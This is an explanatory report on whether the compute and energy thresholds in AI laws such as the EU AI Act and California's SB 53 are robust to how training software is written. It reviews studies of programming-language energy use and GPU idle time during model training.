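# Are FLOP and energy thresholds in AI regulation robust to how the training software is written?

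## What do the thresholds measure, and which laws use them?

Several AI laws impose duties on developers based on how much arithmetic they used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. The number is convenient for lawmakers because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can calculate the size of a run before it begins. The AI Act also requires developers to record how much energy their models consume.

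FLOP and energy figures both depend on a computer program, which can be written in many ways. Researchers in "green software", a field that measures the electricity programs use, have found that programs doing the same job can use very different amounts. If training software varied in the same way, two companies could train the same model, report different figures and fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold. Whether this can happen depends first on what each law counts.

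### Operations and energy

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The thresholds for models are set in total FLOP. Chip makers instead advertise a speed, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Writers often confuse the two. For example, *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives an EU total in "FLOPS", a spelling engineers usually use for the speed.

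A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a realistic speed for a data-centre graphics processor of 2023, would take almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would take about 29 days. Both runs have the same legal effect because the total number of operations is the same.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. It is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Energy is measured in joules or in kilowatt-hours, each of which is 3.6 million joules. A chip that draws 700 watts for a full day uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours. A chip also draws power while it waits for data from memory or from other chips, so a program that keeps it waiting can use more energy for the same number of operations.

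### Where the operations come from

A language model is a neural network, which holds a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer runs tokens through the network, multiplying values by parameters and adding the products, to get a probability for every possible next token. It then measures the error by comparing this prediction with the token that actually follows. The backward pass works through the network in reverse to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The computer then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with new text. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens this way.

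Almost all the arithmetic happens in the two passes, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. One figure can therefore replace separate limits on model size and training data, which is how the European Commission defends the measure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also concedes there that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

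*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives other arguments for using compute: it is quantifiable, regulators can verify it afterwards, and very large runs cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But the article also notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset. The AI Act uses cumulative training compute, which also includes work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The article recommends treating any threshold as a filter that prompts closer examination of a model, with some mechanism for updating the number.

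### The lines in law

The table sets out the main operation thresholds as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Line | What crossing it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model, whose provider must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training data | In use; the guidelines are not binding |
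| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Creates a rebuttable presumption that leads to classification as a model with systemic risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Makes the developer a "frontier developer"; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
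| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently 10^26 operations | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 FLOP/s for a computing cluster | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is the Commission's own interpretation of the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks, but includes no simple test for providers to apply. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model's actual abilities can override the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an exceptionally versatile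 model trained with less than 10^23 is inside it. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Several of its earlier reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but it decided they were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the threshold depends partly on which models the Commission considers typical.

The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself and has greater legal consequences. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Companies allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run and, if the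 estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring the total. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25. This rounding introduces an error of at most 5 per cent, and the second digit means little unless the underlying estimate is stable to within about the same margin.

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, once a model is classified, its provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

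A provider can rebut the presumption but bears the burden of proof. Suitable evidence includes benchmark results, forecasts of results based on smaller models, and details of the architecture and data. Safety measures do not help, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still presents the risk they address. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and end only if it accepts the argument. The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the 10^25 figure, so a provider just above it should have an easier case than one at ten times the amount. The case should also get easier each year, because the Commission has declined to tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the 10^25 figure stays the same until somebody amends it.

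California has no comparable procedure, because the operation count is part of the definition of a frontier model. The total includes later fine-tuning and modifications as well as initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the law applies even to developers who have only started a qualifying run. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. These companies must publish a safety framework and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks. A smaller company above 10^26 operations must still report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. An error in the operation count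 therefore has greater consequences for a large company than for a small one.

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Programmers can do part of a network's arithmetic with integers, and if the laws are read literally, that part would count in California but not in the EU.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

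President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure to use a compute threshold, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, although real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical maximum. Because the cluster threshold was based on the hardware's theoretical maximum, the efficiency of the software did not affect whether a cluster was covered.

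### The review of the 10^25 figure

The European Commission had not changed the 10^25 figure by early December 2026, and it appears to have adopted no delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) to do so. Article 51 requires it to act "when necessary" for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", and pressure to use that power has grown for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision.

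The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of the Digital Omnibus, its wider simplification of digital rules. When it published that proposal in November 2025, the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) and others that the Commission had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold. An internal Commission document then raised expectations of an update. According to press coverage summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the document tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for 2026 and postponed work on the supplementary qualitative criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

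The Omnibus has since become law, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists no new threshold among the developments of November. The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so even one adopted in December would be unlikely to take effect before 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, using a threshold that dates from 2023.

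### Energy figures

No AI law sets an energy threshold above which a model's developer takes on new duties. The AI Act does require providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, but a provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The European Commission can prescribe a measurement method but has not yet done so, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given this work low priority for the year.

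The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 sets an electrical threshold for data centres. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report each year on their energy consumption, water use and waste heat, among other things. The threshold measures capacity. Equipment drawing 500 kilowatts continuously would use about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours in a year, but the duty to report applies even if the equipment uses less. A more efficient training program would therefore lower the energy use the operator reports without removing the duty to report it.

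### Three tests of robustness

A threshold can be robust in one respect but not in another, so the following sections apply three separate tests to operation counts and energy readings.

Agreement between methods means that two accepted ways of measuring the same training run give nearly the same number. The EU lets providers choose how to estimate compute and describes two methods. An architecture-based estimate starts from the size of the model and the amount of data, while a hardware-based estimate starts from the chips and how long they ran. If one gave 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.1 × 10^25 for the same run, whether the provider had to notify the Commission would depend on which method it chose.

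A measure of a training run is independent of implementation if training the same model with different software or hardware gives nearly the same number. Implementation here means how a developer carries out a given computation: the programming language, libraries, compiler, low-level code for the chips, number format and hardware settings. The green-software findings call into question whether measures pass this test, though an operation count might pass it where an energy reading fails.

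Tracking capability is the hardest of the three requirements to meet. Models with similar numbers must have similar capabilities, now and in later years. An exact count that does not depend on the software would still fail this requirement if developers learned to build a more capable model with the same amount of arithmetic. The laws count operations to find models that might be dangerous, so a precise count does not help if it picks out the wrong models.

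## How much does the programming language change the energy a program uses?

In the most widely quoted ranking of programming languages by energy use, Python programs used about 76 times as much energy as C programs that solved the same problems. Later researchers repeated the measurements with better controls and found that the language has almost no effect on the power a computer draws. The language affects energy use mainly through running time, which also depends on the compiler, the libraries and the programmer's code.

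The energy a program uses is its average power multiplied by its running time, and software can change both. Modern processors have several cores, each able to execute its own stream of instructions. A program that spreads its work over four cores may finish much sooner but draw more power, because it keeps more of the processor busy. Running times alone therefore do not show which of two programs used more energy.

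### The ranking of 27 languages

*Energy Efficiency across Programming Languages* (Pereira, Couto and colleagues, 2017) measured the energy used by programs in 27 languages, extending a ranking of ten languages that Couto, Pereira and colleagues (2017) had published a month earlier. The programs came from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection of solutions to set problems. The study used ten problems, including a physics simulation, a fractal drawing and a search for patterns in DNA sequences. Most of the solutions are 20 to 300 lines long.

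For each language, Pereira and colleagues ran the fastest available solution to each problem ten times on a desktop computer with a four-core Intel processor. They took their energy figures from Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), a feature Intel introduced in 2011. RAPL estimates the energy that the processor and memory use and keeps a running total in a counter. A measuring program subtracts the counter's value before a test from its value afterward. According to *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026), RAPL has become the usual basis for studies of software energy.

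The C programs used the least energy, an average of 57.86 joules in 2.02 seconds. The table gives selected results as multiples of the C values. The last column is average power relative to C, calculated by dividing energy by time.

| Language | Energy | Time | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rust | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| C++ | 1.34 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Java | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.05 |
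| Go | 3.23 | 2.83 | 1.14 |
| JavaScript | 4.45 | 6.52 | 0.68 |
| TypeScript | 21.50 | 46.20 | 0.47 |
| Lua | 45.98 | 82.91 | 0.55 |
| Python | 75.88 | 71.90 | 1.06 |
| Perl | 79.58 | 65.79 | 1.21 |

A compiler translates languages such as C and Rust into machine instructions before the program runs. Python and Perl usually use an interpreter, which works through the code during the run, and this takes extra steps. Programs in compiled languages averaged 120 joules, and those in interpreted languages averaged 2,365.

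Energy and time mostly rise together in the table, but not in proportion. The TypeScript programs drew less than half the power of the C programs on average, while the Perl programs drew a fifth more than the C programs. On a problem that builds and discards large trees, a Chapel program finished in 7.3 seconds and a Pascal program took 16.1, but the Pascal program used about 10 per cent less energy. Pereira and colleagues concluded that a faster language is not always more energy-efficient, although the five most efficient languages overall were also the five fastest, in the same order.

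Repeat measurements have produced nearly the same ranking of languages. *Ranking Programming Languages by Energy Efficiency* (Pereira, Couto et al., 2021) repeated the comparison with nine tasks from Rosetta Code, a teaching site whose contributors write for clarity more than speed. Only one language changed position. *Programming languages ranking based on energy measurements* (Gordillo, Calero, Moraga et al., 2024) used a hardware meter instead of RAPL's estimates and found no significant difference in the ranking. These programs therefore do differ in energy use, but a ranking cannot show whether the languages cause the differences.

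### From language to energy

In *It's Not Easy Being Green*, Van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) examined whether the choice of language itself causes the differences in energy use, partly because industry speakers were already using the ranking as advice. One keynote speaker warned that choosing Python over Rust could mean a 75-fold difference in energy. The paper appeared at ASE, a software engineering conference, in November 2025.

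Their model follows the influence of a language step by step:

1. The language limits the design of the language implementation, meaning the compiler or interpreter and its supporting software. Java, for example, needs a garbage collector, a component that frees memory the program no longer uses.
2. The language implementation affects the running time.
3. The application code also affects the running time, through the programmer's choice of algorithm, data structures and libraries. It largely determines how many cores the program uses, and it influences how often the processor fetches data from memory.
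4. The number of active cores and, to a lesser extent, the memory traffic determine the power.
5. Power multiplied by time gives the energy.

In the model, the programming language can also affect energy use in one minor way. Its garbage collector or compiler can run in the background on extra cores, which raises power draw.

A ranking by language hides differences between implementations of the same language. Python's standard interpreter is CPython, but PyPy runs Python with a just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used parts of a program into machine instructions while the program runs. On the same source code, PyPy was about 1.25 times as fast as CPython. LuaJIT, the equivalent for Lua, was about five times as fast as the ordinary Lua interpreter. Energy use fell by similar factors.

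Van Kempen and colleagues also inspected the earlier measuring tool, because its published data files included negative energy readings, which are physically impossible. They found three mistakes:

- The energy counter occupies only the lower 32 bits of its register, but the tool read the reserved upper bits as well.
- The counter returns to zero when it is full, as a car's odometer does, and at high power this takes only about 60 seconds. The tool read the counter only at the start and end of a test, so it could miss a reset.
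- The tool converted the readings into decimal numbers before subtracting one from the other, which gives a negative or otherwise wrong answer after a reset.

Van Kempen and colleagues expect that the original team discarded the impossible values as outliers, so the mistakes probably had little effect on the published ranking. Their own tool reads the counter once a second, ignores the reserved bits and subtracts before converting.

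They used this tool to measure 118 of the original programs, covering eleven languages. They added 18 programs from SPEC CPU 2017, an industry test suite in C, C++ and Fortran, and 22 Java applications from the DaCapo suite. Some of the Java applications have millions of lines of code, so the study tested more than toy problems. The test server had two Intel processors and 128 logical cores (the number of cores available to software).

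In the central experiment, each program ran on one core, with the processors held at their lowest clock frequency. The average power was then 189.8 watts in every language, give or take 0.5 watts. Because power was nearly constant, a program's energy use was proportional to its running time, whatever its language.

RAPL measures whole processors, so the 189.8 watts include more than a hundred idle cores, and the one working core adds little to the total. The experiment shows that the language made no practical difference to this server's power, but a modest difference in the working core's power could have gone undetected. Such a difference would matter more with every core busy.

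The older desktop measurements offer a partial check, because idle cores made up less of that total. On a problem about reordering a list of numbers, the programs in JavaScript, TypeScript, Dart and Lua drew 12 to 14 watts, those in C, Rust and Java drew 36 to 38, and those in Python, Perl and Ruby drew about 45. The Computer Language Benchmarks Game's *Energy Efficiency of Programming Languages* attributes the largest of these gaps to the number of cores in use. In the Game's own timings, the Lua program kept one core busy and the Perl program kept four busy. Perl therefore finished in 249 seconds on the desktop, against 635 for Lua, but used a third more energy. The smaller gap between 36 and 45 watts could come from differences in core use, clock speed or the kinds of instruction each program executed, and Pereira and colleagues did not separate these causes.

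Van Kempen and colleagues also let programs use more cores and fitted a curve to the results. On their server, the average power in watts with x active cores was roughly

P(x) = 246 + 31 log₂ x.

Each doubling of the number of cores therefore added about 31 watts. Using two cores instead of one raised power by 13 per cent, so the second core saved energy if it made the program more than 13 per cent faster. With all 128 cores active, the formula gives 463 watts, less than twice the power for one core. The formula fits the data only loosely (R² = 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and other machines would have different constants. Memory used only 2 to 8 per cent as much energy as the processors.

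### Where the odd results came from

TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript, so every valid JavaScript program is also a valid TypeScript program. Yet in the 2017 ranking, TypeScript used 4.8 times as much energy as JavaScript and took 7.1 times as long, even though the researchers ran both with the same software. Van Kempen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of cores the programs used. For example, on the fractal problem the JavaScript program used 28 cores on average and the TypeScript program used one, which made it 21 times slower. The TypeScript compiler accepted all the JavaScript programs after small edits to four of them, and they ran equally fast in either language.

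However, the number of cores does not explain everything in the original data. On the list-reordering problem, the TypeScript program took 517 seconds and the JavaScript program took 34, but they drew 13 and 12 watts, so both probably used a single core. The slower program must have done the work less efficiently. The 2017 ranking averaged the raw times of at most nine programs per language, so this program accounts for at least 60 per cent of TypeScript's total running time.

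A similar outlier distorted the result for C++. C++ includes nearly all of C, and compilers usually treat the two the same way, but C++ appeared to use 34 per cent more energy than C and take 56 per cent longer. The difference came from one problem, which searches text with regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns. The C program used a library called PCRE, and the C++ program used a slower one from the Boost collection. Van Kempen and colleagues found that the C++ program took 8.9 times as long. When they compiled the C programs as C++, with minor changes where necessary, the programs took the same time and used the same energy.

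The same measurements from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game can make C++ look more than twice as slow as C or equally fast, depending on how they are averaged. Dividing the mean C++ time by the mean C time gives 1.56. Using geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme values, gives 1.34, and using medians gives 1.03. Dividing the C++ time by the C time for each problem gives ratios with a mean of 2.37 but a median of exactly 1.00. The outlier that raised the mean disappeared from a subsequent study, after programmers contributed faster versions for both languages that used the same library.

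Java's score included a warm-up period. Java relies on a just-in-time compiler, so a program runs slowly at first and speeds up as the compiler translates more of it. Many benchmark programs finish within seconds, so a single run is largely warm-up. Van Kempen and colleagues repeated each Java program within one continuous run. The first pass of the fractal program took 2.7 times as long as the average over 15 passes, and the first pass of the list-reordering program took 1.4 times as long. Over all the Java programs, repetition improved time and energy efficiency by 80 per cent on average. In a program that runs for weeks, the warm-up would account for a negligible share of the time and energy used.

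Garbage collection had a smaller effect on most programs. Switching off Go's garbage collector made the tree-building program run 2.8 times as fast, but the average gain over all the Go programs was only 15 per cent in both time and energy. Real applications usually need a garbage collector, although developers can tune it.

### Compilers, threads and power settings

Koedijk and Oprescu (2022), in *Finding Significant Differences in the Energy Consumption when Comparing Programming Languages*, compared eight languages using programs from the same collection. C and C++ used the least energy overall, but they used more when the researchers kept compiler options to a minimum. For some comparisons, they could not establish any difference in energy use. They also found that a shorter running time does not always mean lower energy use. This is compatible with van Kempen and colleagues' finding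 that energy use is proportional to running time, because that relation holds only when the number of cores and the clock frequency are fixed. Van Kempen and colleagues also argue that Koedijk and Oprescu's comparison has the same limitations as the original ranking.

Even within one language, the choice of compiler can greatly change the energy a program uses. Stoico, Dragomir and Lago (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Performance and Energy Usage of Compiled Python*, ran seven Python programs with CPython and with eight compilers, on one core at a fixed frequency. Three of the compilers, Codon, PyPy and Numba, cut both time and energy by more than 90 per cent. The programmers had to make small changes to the code, such as declaring data types, but kept the same sequence of steps. PyPy's gain was far larger than the 1.25-fold speed-up that van Kempen and colleagues measured. This may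 be because Stoico and colleagues excluded programs that used external libraries, while the fastest solutions in the benchmark collection sometimes depend on them. A new compiler for Python has little to improve if a library written in C already does most of the computation.

Lübke, Stoll and colleagues at the University of Potsdam tested software closer to the kind that runs on supercomputers in *HPC Benchmark Game*. They took four scientific programs, each written by an experienced programmer in a different language (C, C++, Fortran or Julia), and rewrote each one in the other three. They ran all versions on a 128-core machine and divided the work the same way in each, which removed the main flaw of the earlier comparisons.

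Energy again rose roughly in line with running time, with some exceptions. In a diffusion simulation, for example, versions built with different compilers took about the same time but used different amounts of energy. Julia used around nine times as much energy as C with the best compiler. The differences among C, C++ and Fortran were much smaller, and the compiler often mattered more than the language. On an image-processing program, switching from the fastest compiler to the GNU compiler made the C version 4.3 times slower and the Fortran version 6.8 times slower. Over all four programs, Fortran with an Intel compiler used less energy than C with the GNU compiler, although C with an Intel compiler used the least of the three.

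The Potsdam study also qualifies van Kempen and colleagues' advice to use many cores. A thread is a stream of instructions that a program can run alongside others, normally one per core. The diffusion program took 174 seconds and 56 kilojoules with one thread, 59.1 seconds and 21 kilojoules with 32, and 59.6 seconds and 25 kilojoules with 128. The threads beyond 32 raised the power without shortening the run, so the program used over 17 per cent less energy with 32 threads than with 128. This agrees with the formula from the other server, which implies that extra cores save energy only if they make the program noticeably faster.

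An operator can also change how much energy a program uses without editing the program. *How to Increase Energy Efficiency with a Single Linux Command* (2025) reports that lowering a server processor's maximum power from 150 to 120 watts made two of its test programs more efficient with very little loss of speed. It suggests that many programs could save 20 to 25 per cent of their energy in exchange for a few per cent more running time. Energy is therefore proportional to time only while the hardware settings stay the same.

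### The same arithmetic at different energy costs

The comparison closest to AI training is a test of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Van Kempen and colleagues multiplied two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, first with a simple C++ program that used three nested loops and then with a Python program that used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work. The Python program was 84 times as fast and used 1/44 as much energy, although Python ranks near the bottom of the language table and C++ near the top.

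NumPy passes the multiplication to code that specialists wrote in a low-level language. That code divides the work among many cores and uses vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. It also processes the matrices in blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast cache, so the processor spends less time waiting for main memory. These techniques don't change the amount of arithmetic. By the standard method, each program needs about 2 × 10^12 floating-point operations, half of them multiplications and half additions.

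The faster program was 84 times as fast and used 1/44 of the energy, so it must have drawn about 1.9 times the power. This is close to what the formula for the server predicts for a program using all 128 cores. The shorter run saved far more energy than the higher power added. Python code that does the multiplication without a library is slower still. Van Kempen and colleagues cite earlier work in which NumPy made such code up to 60,000 times as fast.

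A program's language adds little to an estimate of its energy use once the running time, number of cores and hardware settings are known. The choice of language still matters in practice because some language implementations take much longer to do the same job, as The Computer Language Benchmarks Game points out in reply to van Kempen and colleagues. But programmers can change energy use by a factor of ten to a hundred through the code and libraries they choose, sometimes without changing language. The energy used by general-purpose software therefore depends heavily on implementation. In the matrix test, however, the operation count would have been the same for both programs.

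## Do these differences carry over to training AI models?

The gap between programming languages mostly disappears in training large neural networks. Developers usually write training programs in Python, which ranks near the bottom of the energy tables, but compiled routines on graphics processors (GPUs) do almost all the arithmetic. Other software choices still affect energy use. In tests on small clusters, researchers typically saved 3 to 30 per cent of training energy without changing the model's mathematics. Some comparisons of complete software packages show larger differences.

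### Who does the work

A training program runs on both an ordinary processor (the CPU) and a GPU. The CPU executes the Python code, which calls a library such as PyTorch. For each step of the calculation, the library selects a kernel (a compiled routine that runs on the GPU) and adds it to a queue. The GPU works through the queue while the CPU prepares the next entries. In the matrix test, NumPy also used compiled code for the calculation, but that code ran on the same chip as Python.

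*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes this balance for the Allen Institute for AI's training software. If the CPU submits a block of work in less time than the GPU takes to execute it, the CPU gets ahead and keeps the GPU busy. Otherwise, the GPU empties the queue and sits idle.

Suppose the CPU takes 1 millisecond to submit a block and the GPU takes 5 to execute it. Python code four times as slow would not lengthen the run, because the CPU would still submit each block faster than the GPU could execute it. Python code ten times as slow would take 10 milliseconds per block, leaving the GPU idle half the time. The CPU can catch up during the backward pass, because that pass contains about twice as much GPU work as the forward pass and PyTorch submits it from compiled C++ code.

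Measurements of GPU time and energy fit this description. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) examined the training of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on eight AMD GPUs. Matrix multiplication took about 60 per cent of the time in the forward and backward passes. *Magneton* (Pan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined eight machine-learning systems and attributed nearly all their energy use to operators, the basic steps such as matrix multiplication and communication between GPUs.

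### How much can Python cost?

If the GPUs spend 2 per cent of a run waiting for Python, rewriting the Python code in C can save at most 2 per cent of the time. A 100-day run would still take at least 98 days. This limit holds whether Python is 5 or 76 times slower than C, because the 2 per cent already includes the effect of Python's slowness. In general, if the GPUs wait for a fraction f of a run that lasts a time T, removing the wait shortens the run to (1 − f)T. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which limits the time saved by speeding up one part of a program to that part's share of the total time.

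The energy saving is usually smaller still, because a GPU with no kernel to execute draws only tens of watts (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026, *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*). If a GPU draws 700 watts when busy and 70 when idle, a 2 per cent wait accounts for about 0.2 per cent of its energy. The share is higher when one GPU's delay holds up the others, which may be running a communication kernel that repeatedly checks for data. Braga and colleagues report that a GPU stalled this way draws nearly as much power as one doing useful work. Even then, a 2 per cent wait accounts for at most about 2 per cent of the energy.

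A developer cannot tell from the usual utilisation counter how much of the time a GPU spends waiting, because the counter treats a GPU as busy even when it is waiting inside a communication kernel. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) examined a system running an already trained model on four GPUs. With only six CPU cores, most of the reported GPU activity was waiting. Increasing this to 32 cores cut the waiting time but changed the duration of the computing kernels by less than 1 per cent.

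### When the GPU runs out of work

The limit offers little reassurance when the GPU spends a large share of its time waiting, as it can in small jobs. The GPU finishes sooner if it receives fewer tokens at a time, but the CPU still has to submit the same number of kernels. In Kurzynski and colleagues' tests, the gaps between kernels stayed roughly the same length, so they made up a larger share of short steps. Processing one sequence at a time gave about 30 per cent lower throughput than processing several, although a poorly optimised attention routine caused part of that loss.

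Faster GPUs make the problem worse. Tao and colleagues point out that a new generation of chips speeds up the computation more than it speeds up the Python work. A batch that kept an older GPU busy may therefore leave a newer one idle.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to these waits. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The software has to sort the tokens by expert, which adds many short kernels. In an older version of the Allen Institute's program, the CPU also had to stop in every mixture-of-experts layer until it received the number of tokens going to each expert. Tao and colleagues removed that stop by keeping the counts on the GPU.

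*FlashMoE* (2025) reports an extreme case in which existing programs launched up to 550 kernels in a single forward pass. In a test on two Nvidia A100s, GPUs were idle for up to 90 per cent of the time. A replacement that did everything in one kernel reached 93 per cent utilisation, compared with 14 per cent for one of the existing programs. Communication caused part of the idle time, so a faster language alone would not have recovered all of it.

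Data preparation can also leave a GPU idle. Braga and colleagues found that two small image-recognition models spent up to 20 per cent of their training time loading data, and a medical-imaging model spent about 32 per cent preparing images on the CPU. The language models in the study had no comparable delay. Forward and backward passes took around 90 per cent of their training time, and most of the rest went to updating parameters and synchronising GPUs.

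Large jobs also take time to start before training begins. On the cluster in *BootSeer* (2025), jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically took six or seven minutes to start, and the worst cases took 15 minutes or more. Seven minutes is less than 0.02 per cent of a 29-day run. If failures forced a restart every day, startup would take up about 0.5 per cent of the run.

### Classical machine learning on CPUs

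Some studies find large differences between programming languages in machine learning, but they tested classical algorithms. These algorithms fit relatively simple statistical models, such as decision trees, and usually run on a CPU.

*Benchmarking Energy and Performance of Standard Machine Learning Libraries* (Kont, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, compared Python, Julia and C++ using a standard library for each (scikit-learn for Python, MLJ for Julia and mlpack for C++). Kont trained and tested five classifiers on more than 550,000 credit-card transactions, running each program 30 times on an Intel laptop processor and subtracting the computer's idle power. Python used the least energy for every algorithm except the support vector machine, for which C++ used the least. Julia generally used the most. The programs also differed in accuracy, so they did not all train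 equivalent models.

Marini, Pampaloni and colleagues (2025), in *Green AI*, obtained nearly the opposite ranking. They tested seven algorithms in five languages on an Apple M2 chip, with 30 repetitions and three small datasets of 150 to about 4,900 rows. Training all seven algorithms took 37 times as much energy in R as in C++, and about 16 times as much in Python as in C++. When the trained models made predictions, the largest gap was 54-fold, between Java and MATLAB.

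Both studies used scikit-learn for Python and mostly mlpack for C++, so the languages and libraries cannot explain why the rankings differ. The amount of data is one likely cause, since fixed overhead matters more when a dataset has only 150 rows. Another difference is that Kont measured the complete program, including start-up and data loading, while Marini and colleagues measured only the code that trained a model or made predictions.

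The individual results in *Green AI* show that the totals are a poor basis for comparing the languages. The table gives the training energy relative to C++, calculated from the published values.

| Algorithm | C++ | Java | Python | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Decision tree | 1 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Random forest | 1 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 15 |
| Support vector machine | 1 | 0.08 | 75 | 33 |
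| Logistic regression | 1 | 20 | 7.8 | 522 |

R used 522 times as much energy as C++ for logistic regression but only a quarter as much for nearest neighbours. A general overhead from using R could not produce both results. Logistic regression accounts for 71 per cent of R's total, and without it the gap between R and C++ falls from 37-fold to about 12-fold. Marini and colleagues suspect that the implementation of an algorithm matters more than the language. They left out neural networks because these depend on GPUs, so their 37-fold and 54-fold gaps are not direct evidence about training a language model.

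### Comparing neural-network software

Early comparisons of neural-network software looked at frameworks, the libraries developers use to build and train models. In 2022, Georgiou and colleagues compared two Python frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training* (2023) summarises their results: TensorFlow used less energy for training, and PyTorch used less for inference (running a finished model).

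Two years later, Alizadeh and Castor (2024) measured inference with several frameworks in a paper also titled *Green AI*. On image models, MXNet outperformed the other frameworks when processing one image at a time, but performed almost the same as PyTorch when processing 64 at a time. Larger batches give the GPU more work for each instruction from the CPU, which may be why the difference nearly disappeared. Both studies tested versions of software that has since changed considerably, so their rankings are mainly of historical interest.

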